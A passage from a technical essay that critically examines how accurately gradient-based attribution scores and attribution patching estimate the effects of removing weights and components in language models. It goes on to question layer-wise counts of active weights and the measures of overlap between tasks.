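Later layers can also make up for a missing part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, using prompts about facts. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the final logits with the damage from ablating it. The two measures agreed only in the late layers. The direct contribution was larger for most prompts and layers, because later layers changed their outputs in ways that offset the ablation.

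A gradient passes through the later layers and includes their response to a small change, so this result doesn't count directly against gradient scores. However, the gradient misses any response that begins only after a large change. For example, let f = a + ReLU(1 − a), where a is the output of one part of the model and the second term is a backup that switches on when a falls below 1. At a = 2 the backup is off, so the first-order estimate is that removing a will lower f by 2. Removing a actually lowers f by only 1, from 2 to 1, because the backup switches on.

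### Attribution patching against real interventions

Most measurements of these errors concern activations, not weights. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value on a slightly different prompt, and measure the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates the change with a gradient. If a is the activation, δ the change in it and M the output measure, the true effect and the estimate are

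$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Replacing the activation in the estimate with a weight w and setting δ = −w gives the negative of the weight-times-gradient score. The two methods make the same approximation, so the errors of one are a rough guide to the errors of the other.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), an early test, compared estimated and measured effects for the connections between components. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the estimates were typically about twice the true effects. But the method was better than a slower automated search at finding the connections that matter for a task, so estimates of the wrong size can still be useful for ranking.

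Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ran a much broader comparison, covering 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to nine billion weights. In one task, the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the second prompt swaps the names. In the other two, the model recalls a fact or continues with a number larger than a given one, and the second prompt contains a random token. For each combination, Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of the true effects. The table covers six of the combinations and three corrections: adding the second-order Taylor term, adding it in five smaller steps, and using integrated gradients with ten points.

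| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, larger number | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |
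| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

Plain attribution patching had an error above 40% in all five models tested on facts, and the error was not clearly lower in the larger models. The prompt also changes in different ways in the fact and name tasks, so part of the gap between the tasks may come from the random tokens.

The estimates predicted the ranking of effects somewhat better than their sizes. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts, where the error in size was 52%. The ranks of individual components could still be far off. For example, a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but the estimates ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

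Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the network downstream of the component. The curvature of the output through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of a neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%. The smoothness of an activation function such as SiLU is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a neuron's score is.

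Accuracy also varies a good deal between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tried both kinds of patching on two models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) describes a case where the estimate works well. The experiment scaled down the residual stream at one token and one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using eight worked solutions to maths problems. Where the effects were largest, the median drop in the answer's log-probability was within about 10% of the first-order estimate. The median can be this close even if individual estimates are much too high or too low.

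*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the errors also follow patterns. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, many components had errors of the same sign, and a component's error tended to recur across prompts for the same task. If errors in the scores of weights follow the same patterns, averaging scores over 64 texts, as Wang and colleagues do, will not remove them, and summing scores over many weights will make them add up.

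### Removing many weights together

Removing a single weight is a far smaller change than removing an attention head, and Taylor estimates are more accurate for smaller changes. Suppose the input of 5 to the sigmoid comes from 500 weights that each contribute 0.01. Each weight then scores 0.0000665, and removing it lowers the output by 0.0000668, so every score is accurate to about half a percent. But accurate scores for single weights can still add up to a poor estimate for the group. The 500 scores sum to 0.033, while removing all 500 weights lowers the output by 0.493.

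For a group S of weights, the Taylor series to second order is

$$f(w) - f(w_S = 0) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j \in S} w_i w_j\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}$$

The first sum adds up the scores. The second includes a term for every pair of weights, and the score for a single weight contains none of these terms. In the chain with weights 2 and 3, the scores sum to 12. The mixed second derivative is 1 and appears twice in the second sum, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (2 × 3) = 6. Subtracting it from 12 gives 6, the true effect of removing both weights. The summed scores overestimate the effect of removing weights that depend on each other, like these, and underestimate it for weights that can replace each other, like the pair under the cap.

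There are soon too many interactions to measure. Removing 1,500 weights involves about 1.1 million pairs, before counting groups of three or more. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note that a complete causal account of n components takes 2ⁿ forward passes, one for each subset. For 30 components, that is more than a billion passes.

Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* while trying to reduce the computation that models need. For each input, they switch off the neurons and attention heads with the lowest scores. The score is the activation times the gradient of the next token's log-probability. They tested the models on the TruthfulQA question set and used BLEU to measure how closely the answers matched reference answers (higher is better). The results with half of the units switched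 off were as follows.

| Score used to choose the units | Phi-2 | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of activation | 25.3 | 6.95 | 13.58 |
| Activation × gradient, absolute | 23.7 | 3.06 | 10.08 |
| Activation × gradient, signed | 22.5 | 0.96 | 4.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 23.4 | 1.56 | – |
| Corrected score | 29.6 | 8.04 | 24.48 |
| Nothing switched off | 33.9 | 10.72 | 26.52 |

The gradient scores did worse than the plain size of the activation in all three models. Integrated gradients hardly helped, although they are more accurate for one neuron at a time. They gave results similar to activation times gradient, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the first-order estimate is accurate. Supporting that conclusion would require the true effects of removing single neurons, which a BLEU score measured after removing many at once doesn't provide. The results fit better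 with the other half of their argument, that switching off some neurons changes the scores of the rest, in the same layer and in later ones.

The sign of the score may matter here too. Removing neurons in order of lowest signed score starts with those with the most negative scores, which have large estimated effects. Ranking by absolute score keeps these neurons, and it did better in every model.

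The corrected score adds the following amount to the signed score of neuron i, where $x_k$ is the activation of neuron k and F is the model's output:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert x_i\rvert\,\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k}\right)^2}$$

The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction in effect mixes the size of the activation into the score. Its derivation also assumes that the scores in every layer have the same total, which is exactly true only in special cases such as ReLU stacks without biases. The correction is useful for deciding what to switch off, but these results don't show that it better estimates what one neuron does.

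### Testing individual weights

No published work seems to compare weight-times-gradient scores with the actual effects of removing individual weights from a language model. Wang and colleagues check their findings by pruning half of a model, and Datta and colleagues mask whole sets of weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) comes closest. It removes single weights from a transformer with few non-zero weights, and records how far the predicted probabilities shift at each token and how much the average loss rises. A test of the scores would need direct measurements like these, but the paper's method doesn't include a gradient estimate to compare them with.

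Testing the score against actual removal is feasible on a sample of weights. Ablating 10,000 weights from different layers, with high and low scores, takes 10,000 forward passes per text. Rounding is a harder obstacle. Wang and colleagues count a weight as active if its score exceeds 0.00002, in logit units. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near a logit of 20 are 0.125 apart, so an effect that small would usually be lost to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic the gap is about 0.000002, but rounding errors also accumulate over dozens of layers. The gradient has an advantage here because it doesn't require subtracting two almost equal outputs.

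### Remedies and their cost

The passes needed for one text differ enormously between methods.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-times-gradient score, all weights | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, all components | 2 | 1 |
| Second-order correction, one component | 1 | 2 |
| Second-order correction in K steps, one component | K | 2K |
| Gradient averaged over S points, one weight | S | S |
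| Gradient averaged over S points, all weights scaled together | S | S |
| Ablation of each of N weights | N + 1 | 0 |

Zhang and Wang compute the second-order term by backpropagating through the gradient itself, which avoids writing out the Hessian. The correction works well when the curve bends gently, as in the first row of their results, but it can fail when the change is large. For Pythia-410M on the name task, it more than doubled the error, and only smaller steps reduced the error again. In the sigmoid example, the second-order term raises the estimate from 0.033 to 0.115, which is still less than a quarter of the true effect. In the redundancy example, the second derivatives are also zero, so the term adds nothing.

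Zhang and Wang also use the extra term to flag unreliable estimates. They divide its absolute value by that of the first-order estimate and flag the estimate if the ratio is high. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The sigmoid example has a ratio of about 2.5, so it would be flagged.

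Using this correction for every weight requires the whole diagonal of the Hessian. Researchers can estimate the diagonal by multiplying the Hessian H by a vector z of random +1s and −1s, and then multiplying the result by z entry by entry:

$$z_i\,(Hz)_i = H_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}\,z_i z_j$$

The sum on the right averages to zero over many random vectors. Each vector requires one forward and two backward passes and covers all the weights at once. But with billions of weights, the sum has billions of terms, so averaging out the noise could take many vectors.

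Using gradients from points between the weight and zero can improve the estimate. In the sigmoid example, the gradient at the midpoint, w = 2.5, gives an estimate of 0.351. Averaging the gradients at w = 1.25 and w = 3.75 gives 0.489, close to the true 0.493. *SAGE* (2024), a paper on evaluating interpretability methods, cites two studies in which integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path, improved on the estimates of attribution patching. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that estimates from midpoint gradients came close to the full effect.

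Using a separate path for each component takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang put the compute for a ten-point average at about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of models with eight billion or more weights, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the second-order correction. Llama-3.1-8B has only 1,024 attention heads but eight billion weights, so using a separate path for every weight is impractical.

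Hardware limits led Wang and colleagues to use a "very rough" calculation. Those limits are a fair reason not to compute second-order terms or separate paths for seven billion weights, but a weaker reason not to ablate a sample of weights, since that needs no more memory than running the model normally.

Removing each of the k highest-scoring weights in turn takes k extra forward passes and identifies those whose scores are too high. It cannot find important weights with low scores, such as the saturated one in the sigmoid example. For a claim about a particular set of weights, a single forward pass with all of them removed gives their exact joint effect on a text, including interactions, so there is no need to add up their scores.

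Zhang, Zheng and Wang sort a layer's components into equal groups by the size of their estimated effects, then sample the same number from each group and measure their effects exactly. They shift all the unmeasured estimates by the median error in this sample and use the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only on those with the largest estimates. Sampling a language model's weights in this way would also show how often important weights get low scores.

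## How many weights are active at each depth

Wang and colleagues used the score to count the active weights in each layer of Llama-2-7B. A weight counts as active if its absolute score, averaged over 64 samples from a dataset, exceeds 0.00002. Each of the 32 layers has about 202 million weights, in four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and three MLP matrices of 4,096 × 11,008.

Five of the seven datasets are tests: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), HumanEval (Python programming), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), SIQA (questions about social situations) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage). The other two are general text, C4 from the web and WikiText-2 from Wikipedia.

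On all five tests, the number of active weights is low in the first layer, rises through the shallow layers to well over 100 million, and falls again in the deep half. In the layers with the highest counts, more than half of the weights are therefore active by this definition. Wang and colleagues infer that a single task involves many weights in the shallow layers but only a few in the deep ones. The curve for Llama-3-8B has the same shape.

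On general text, the shallow layers look much the same, but the deep layers have more active weights, especially on C4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to C4 being less specialised. Averaging the scores before applying the threshold could also produce the difference. For example, if each of the 64 texts gives the same 10 million deep weights a score of 0.0001, the count is 10 million. If the texts come in four equally common kinds, and each kind gives that score to a different 10 million weights, all 40 million have an average of 0.000025. That is still above the threshold, so the count is 40 million, although no single text uses more weights than before. With eight kinds, the average drops to 0.0000125, which is below the threshold, and the count is zero. Counting the active weights on each text and then averaging the counts would avoid this.

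### A pruning check

If few weights matter in the deep half of the model, removing more weights there and fewer in the shallow half should do less damage than removing the same share from every layer. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the share of weights Wanda removed from each layer while keeping the total at half of all weights.

They first convert the count $N_i$ of layer i into a number between 0 and 1, and then convert that number into a sparsity $S_i$, the share of the layer's weights to remove:

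$$N_i' = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{N_i - \mathrm{mean}(N)}{\mathrm{std}(N)} + \frac{\alpha}{i}\right), \qquad S_i = S + \beta S\left(1 - \frac{N_i'}{\mathrm{mean}(N')}\right)$$

The overall sparsity S is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 0.2. A layer whose $N_i'$ equals the mean loses half of its weights, and no layer can lose more than 60%. The layer sparsities always average to S, so the total number of removed weights stays the same. The table shows the calculation for three imaginary layers, assuming that the mean of N′ is 0.53.

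| Layer | Count | α/i | N′ | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 standard deviations below the mean | 2 | 0.50 | 50.6% |
| 10 | 1 standard deviation above the mean | 0.2 | 0.77 | 45.5% |
| 30 | 1 standard deviation below the mean | 0.07 | 0.28 | 54.7% |

The term α/i is a manual adjustment that protects the first layers. Without it, layer 1 in the table would have an N′ of 0.12 and lose about 58% of its weights. The pruning check therefore doesn't test whether the first layers, which have low counts, can do without more of their weights.

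In a 2024 preprint of the study, Wang and colleagues set the sparsities by hand. In the 32-layer models, they removed 45% of the weights in layers 2 to 17 and 55% in the others. They measured the resulting perplexities on WikiText-2.

| Model | Unpruned | Same sparsity everywhere | Sparsity from counts | Sparsity set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 7.26 | 7.19 | 7.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.12 | 6.46 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
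| Llama-2-13B | 4.57 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.54 | 9.06 | 8.69 | – |

Using the counts improved perplexity in all four models. The gain offsets 3% to 11% of the damage from pruning and is largest in Llama-3-8B. But using two hand-set levels worked as well or slightly better wherever both were tried. This supports removing somewhat fewer weights from the shallow half, but doesn't show that the finer detail of the counts is useful. A schedule that raises sparsity steadily with depth would be a good control.

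Across four models and five tests, the count-based sparsities raised 13 scores, lowered 6 and left 1 unchanged. HellaSwag scores rose for every model, but BoolQ scores fell for three of the four, and Llama-2-7B's MMLU score fell from 37.11% to 33.98%.

Much of this could be chance. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/256 (37.11% is 95/256 and 33.98% is 87/256), which suggests that each test had 256 questions. If so, the standard error of a single score is about 3 points, and the drop on MMLU is eight questions. Using the same questions for both models makes the comparison somewhat more precise, depending on how often their answers differ.

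Some of the scores are also close to chance. Unpruned Llama-2-7B scores 53.13% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. On HellaSwag, which has four options, the same model scores 34.77% before pruning and 35.55% after pruning with the count-based sparsities. Tests like these provide little evidence about which layers matter. Perplexity is better evidence because it averages over every token of the test text.

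### What a fixed threshold measures

The count could be lower in deep layers because a few weights there account for most of the effect, or because all the scores there are smaller. Counting the weights above a fixed threshold does not show which explanation is right. Suppose the absolute scores in a layer follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The share above a threshold t is then $e^{-t/m}$. At a threshold of 0.00002, 51% of weights are active in a layer with a mean score of 0.00003, but only 14% are active in a layer with a mean of 0.00001. The scores are equally concentrated in both layers, since the top 59% of weights account for 90% of the total in each.

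The threshold also has no fixed meaning across models. For Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, Wang and colleagues lowered it to 0.000005.

Pre-normalisation, which most current models use, is a reason to expect smaller scores in deep layers. It normalises the vector entering each attention or feed-forward block but leaves the residual stream itself unnormalised. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes pre-normalisation as the de facto standard.

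The stream then grows with depth, for a reason that *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) sets out. If each layer l adds an independent random vector $h_l$ of length 1, the expected squared length of the stream after L layers is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_1 + \dots + h_L\rVert^2\right] = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_l\rVert^2\right] = L$$

because the products of different vectors average to zero. The length is therefore about √L, which is 2 after four layers and 5 after 25. Normalisation divides by this length, so a change of a given size in the stream has less effect on the input of a deep layer than on that of a shallow one.

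A rough model shows what this does to gradients. Suppose the stream has length √l when it enters layer l, and the layer responds to a small change in its normalised input with a change of the same length in a random direction. A change of length d in the stream then leads to an extra change of about d/√l, which is on average at right angles to the first. The squared length of the change grows by a factor of 1 + 1/l. A gradient travelling backwards through the layer grows by the same factor, and the factors for layers k + 1 to L multiply to

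$$\prod_{l=k+1}^{L}\left(1 + \frac{1}{l}\right) = \frac{L+1}{k+1}$$

In a 32-layer model, the gradient with respect to the stream is therefore about 1.7 times (√(33/11)) as long after layer 10 as after layer 32, and about 3.3 times as long after layer 2 as after layer 32. In the exponential example, a threefold difference in the mean score reduced the active share from 51% to 14%.

Deep layers could make up for this by adding larger vectors to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* points out that when the stream has length about √L, a layer needs an output of about that length to change it substantially. In practice, deep layers seem to compensate only partly. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that the variance of the stream grew substantially with depth, while the variance of the attention and feed-forward blocks'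 outputs grew only moderately.

The growth of the residual stream could explain why Wang and colleagues' curve falls over the deeper half of the layers, but not why it climbs over the first few, where the rough model predicts the largest scores. This growth doesn't make the scores wrong, since a weight with a small effect should have a small score. But a low count may mean only that each deep weight has a smaller effect, with the effects spread over as many weights as in the shallow layers. Dividing each layer's scores by their mean before applying the threshold would show whether deep layers rely on fewer weights.

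### Conserved sums of scores

Comparing scores across layers can cause serious errors. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) studied layer-collapse, a failure in which a pruning method removes every weight in one layer while leaving many in others, so the network can't be trained. Methods that ranked weights by gradient-based scores tended to do this to the largest layer.

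The cause is a conservation law, which extends the equal layer totals of plain ReLU networks to other sets of weights. Take a neuron whose weighted input sum is z and whose activation is φ(z), and let R be the output measure being differentiated. The scores of the weights leading out of the neuron and into it sum to

$$S^{\text{out}} = \varphi(z)\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \varphi(z)}, \qquad S^{\text{in}} = z\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial z} = z\,\varphi'(z)\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \varphi(z)}$$

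For ReLU, φ(z) = zφ′(z), so the two sums are equal. Tanaka and colleagues apply this neuron by neuron to show that every set of weights that exactly separates the input from the output has the same total score. In a plain network, a layer's average score is therefore inversely proportional to its size, so the average in a layer of a million weights is a tenth of that in a layer of 100,000. Pruning with a single threshold for the whole network removes the most weights from the largest layer, even though the signal has to pass through it. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem by using non-negative scores and recomputing them after each of many small rounds of pruning.

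Layer size cannot explain Wang and colleagues' curve, because all the layers of Llama-2-7B are the same size. The model's residual connections also break the exact law, but parts of the law still hold. For each SwiGLU neuron, the signed scores of its weights in the up matrix have the same sum as those of its outgoing weights in the down matrix, because the neuron's value is proportional to its up-matrix weights.

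Normalisation adds a different rule. Suppose that multiplying a group of weights by any positive number α leaves the output f unchanged. Then f(αw) is constant in α, and differentiating it at α = 1 gives

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = 0$$

The signed scores of the group therefore sum to zero. Tanaka and colleagues derive this for the weights leading into a unit with batch normalisation, a method common in image networks. In Llama-2-7B, the group is all the matrices that write to the residual stream, which are the token embeddings and every O and down matrix. Doubling all of them doubles the stream at every depth, and the normalisation steps cancel the doubling, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Gemma 3 also normalises the output of each block before adding it to the stream, so the scores of each O matrix and each down matrix sum to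 zero separately. Removing one of these matrices could still do a lot of damage, even though its scores sum to zero.

Datta and colleagues found that the average signed score is close to zero in every layer of LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, and they describe the positive and negative contributions as evenly balanced. The zero-sum rule explains part of the near-zero averages, and the number of weights explains much of the rest, since even a total of 10 spread over 200 million weights averages only 0.00000005.

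Wang and colleagues' counts suggest that positive and negative scores largely cancel. If 100 million weights in a layer have absolute scores above 0.00002, those absolute scores add up to at least 2,000 logit units, whereas a model's top logit is typically in the tens. The signed average can therefore be near zero even when many weights are active. A near-zero average also isn't good evidence that training has balanced the weights, because some of these signed sums are zero in an untrained network too.

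### Evidence without gradients

Counting neurons that are exactly zero avoids the problem of scale. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, did this for a model with 1.5 billion weights, ReLU gates and 5,632 neurons per layer. They had trained it with a penalty on large activations, which left fewer than 30 neurons per layer active on average. Over about a million tokens, the first two layers had the fewest active neurons. The number then rose markedly and fell again across the first half of the network.

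This matches Wang and colleagues' curve, including the climb after the first layers that the growth of the residual stream does not explain. The agreement is encouraging because this method uses neither gradients nor a chosen threshold. However, it covers only feed-forward neurons, and an active neuron doesn't necessarily affect the output. The penalty may also have shaped the result. If deep layers need larger activations to change a residual stream that has grown, the penalty is larger for each active neuron there.

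Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, summarise earlier experiments that deleted or swapped whole layers. Models were highly sensitive to changes in the early and final layers and much less sensitive to changes in the middle, where the later layers were the most expendable. This fits the low count of active weights in the later middle layers, but not the low count in the first layers. A layer with few weights above a threshold can still be essential, either because those few have large effects or because many small effects add up when the whole layer is removed.

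Shao and colleagues also compared the hidden states of adjacent layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. In the later middle layers, such as layers 23 to 28 in one of their plots, the cosine similarity was above 95%. They call these layers idle and regard them as highly redundant. But the growth of the stream produces high similarity by itself. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length √l, the cosine between the states before and after is

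$$\sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}$$

This value is 0.953 for l = 10 and 0.981 for l = 25, although every layer adds a vector of the same length. The deletion experiments are stronger evidence of redundancy because they measure how much the model's performance drops.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) links the weakness of deep layers directly to pre-normalisation. It reports that deeper layers are much less effective than expected in Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models, and its first version put the affected share at nearly half of the layers. The paper argues that the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, faster than in a simple sum of independent vectors. The derivative of a deep block, including its residual connection, then approaches the identity matrix, so the block passes small changes through almost unaltered.

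Sun and colleagues propose multiplying the normalised vector in layer l by 1/√l, which slows the growth of the stream. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) examined another approach, adding layers during training. Models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights grown this way relied more on their later layers than ordinary models did, and growing them helped even when combined with the 1/√l scaling.

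Weak deep layers therefore seem to result at least partly from how current models are built and trained. The effect also worsens with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers and found that ordinary pre-normalised models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512, although the result at 512 comes from a single training run. If the growth of the stream also causes the falling counts, models with the 1/√l scaling should have more active weights in their deep half. Counting those weights would test this explanation directly.

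### Counts, averages and extremes

Datta and colleagues selected the two weights in every million with the most extreme WAG scores and found most of them in the last layers. In Gemma3-12B, up to 6,665 came from one of the last layers, about 15 times as many as an even split over the model's 48 layers would give. This is consistent with the low counts in deep layers, because 6,665 is only 0.003% of that layer's 224 million weights (the paper gives 0.0003%, which appears to be a slip).

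Datta and colleagues also averaged the absolute scores in each layer, and found the highest averages in the early-to-middle layers. The peak was in the middle layers for programming and maths problems and in the early layers for HellaSwag, at the same relative depth in all three models. This broadly agrees with Wang and colleagues' curve, although Datta and colleagues used different models and differentiated the loss instead of a logit. It also gives some support to the idea that the counts largely follow the overall size of the scores.

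The layer with the most active weights can easily differ from the layer with the highest average score or the one with the most extreme score. Suppose two layers have 1,000 weights each, and a weight is active if its absolute score exceeds 0.02.

| | Shallow layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 1,000 weights at 0.03 | 990 weights at 0.005 and 10 at 1 |
| Active weights | 1,000 | 10 |
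| Average score | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Largest score | 0.03 | 1 |

The shallow layer has more active weights and a higher average, but all the most extreme scores are in the deep layer. In a real model, the extreme weights are so rare that they hardly affect the average. The 6,665 extreme weights in Gemma3-12B's last layer would need a mean absolute score of about 0.34 to raise the layer's average by 0.00001.

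The pruning check also reveals little about the extreme weights. It removes at most 60% of any layer, starting with the weights that Wanda ranks lowest, so it mainly tests how many weights of low and medium importance a layer can lose. The extreme weights may help explain why deleting the final layers harms models so much. Masking only those weights, and then only the rest of the layer, would show how much of the damage they account for.

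## Whether different inputs use different weights

Two texts can have the same number of active weights in a layer without having many of them in common. To compare which weights two texts use, Wang and colleagues list the absolute scores of all the weights in a layer as one long vector per text and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors. They call this overlap score LLMDcos:

$$\mathrm{LLMDcos}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{\sum_i A(s_1, w_i)\,A(s_2, w_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i A(s_1, w_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i A(s_2, w_i)^2}}$$

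Absolute scores are never negative, so the overlap lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when no weight scores above zero on both texts, and 1 when one text's scores are a constant multiple of the other's. For example, if three weights score 2, 1 and 0 on one text and 0, 1 and 2 on another, the overlap is 1/5.

The overall size of the scores cancels out when measuring overlap, so scores that shrink with depth can lower the count of active weights in a layer but can't by themselves lower the overlap. *Grad Detect* (2026), a method for detecting when a language model makes things up, compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their size, because size varies with the length of the text.

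Large scores affect the overlap much more than small ones. Suppose one weight scores 100 on both texts, 1,000 other weights score 1 on the first text only, and a different 1,000 score 1 on the second only. The overlap is 10,000/11,000, or 0.91, although each text uses 1,001 weights and they share only one. A high overlap in a layer may therefore come from a few weights with large scores on every text.

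### Overlap by depth and by dataset

Wang and colleagues first compared texts from BoolQ, MMLU and HumanEval in Llama-2-7B, using 64 samples for each pairing (16 for HumanEval with itself). The overlap was notably high in the second layer for every pairing. When the two texts came from different datasets, the overlap was higher in the first 12 layers than in the later ones. When they came from the same dataset, it was about as high in the deep layers as in the shallow ones. Qwen-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B showed the same tendency. Wang and colleagues infer that the shallow layers contain general-purpose weights for understanding text, while the deep layers contain weights for particular tasks.

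Their third finding is that overlap in the deep layers is greater between more closely related datasets. The table gives the average overlap in layers 20 to 30 of Llama-2-7B for seven of the nine datasets they compared.

| | HellaSwag | MMLU | SIQA | PIQA | BoolQ | HumanEval | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| MMLU | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
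| SIQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| PIQA | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| BoolQ | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| HumanEval | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| C4 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Programming problems overlap strongly with one another (0.72) and weakly with everything else. HellaSwag, MMLU and SIQA form a group. The C4 row is harder to interpret, because two C4 texts overlap less (0.14) than a C4 text and a HellaSwag question do (0.17).

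C4 contains web pages of every kind, so its texts have little in common, and this lowers its overlap with every other dataset too. A simple correction removes the effect. If every text's score vector is scaled to length 1, the average overlap between datasets A and B is the dot product of their average vectors. The average overlap between two different texts from A is the squared length of A's average vector. Writing C for the entries of the table, the cosine similarity between the two average vectors is therefore

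$$\frac{C_{AB}}{\sqrt{C_{AA}\,C_{BB}}}$$

The formula also holds for overlaps averaged over several layers. It gives a corrected overlap of 0.84 for MMLU and HellaSwag, and 0.25 for MMLU and HumanEval. C4 and the Wikipedia text of WikiText-2 have a raw overlap of 0.14, but WikiText-2's overlap with itself is 0.16, so the corrected value is 0.94. On average, the two kinds of general text activate almost the same weights in the deep layers, although any two individual texts activate very different ones.

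The correction also undermines one of Wang and colleagues' explanations. Count-based pruning gave better HellaSwag scores and mostly worse BoolQ scores, which they attribute to the calibration set, C4, being closest to HellaSwag and further from BoolQ. This explanation relies on a tiny difference in overlap, 0.17 for HellaSwag and 0.16 for BoolQ, and the correction reverses the order, to 0.51 and 0.64. The ordinary version of Wanda in the comparison also used C4, so closeness to C4 should have helped HellaSwag in both versions.

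### What chance alone gives

Even texts with completely unrelated scores have an overlap well above zero, because all the scores are non-negative. Let the scores in a large layer have mean m and mean square q, with the same distribution on both texts. If a weight's score on one text reveals nothing about its score on the other, the average product of the two scores is m², and the expected overlap is approximately

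$$\frac{m^2}{q}$$

The chance overlap depends only on how unequal the scores are. If the scores are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, their mean is $e^{\mu + s^2/2}$ and their mean square is $e^{2\mu + 2s^2}$, so the chance overlap is $e^{-s^2}$.

| Distribution of the absolute scores | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|
| Half-normal (a bell curve with the signs dropped) | 2/π ≈ 0.64 |
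| Exponential | 0.50 |
| Log-normal, s = 1 | 0.37 |
| Log-normal, s = 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Log-normal, s = 2 | 0.02 |

Two unrelated texts could therefore have an overlap of 0.6, and the overlap could fall from 0.6 to 0.2 between shallow and deep layers without any specialisation. For example, if the scores were log-normal with s = 0.7 in the shallow layers and s = 1.3 in the deep ones, unrelated texts would have overlaps of 0.61 and 0.18. Scores may well be more unequal in deep layers, since Datta and colleagues found most of the extreme scores in the last layers, whatever the task.

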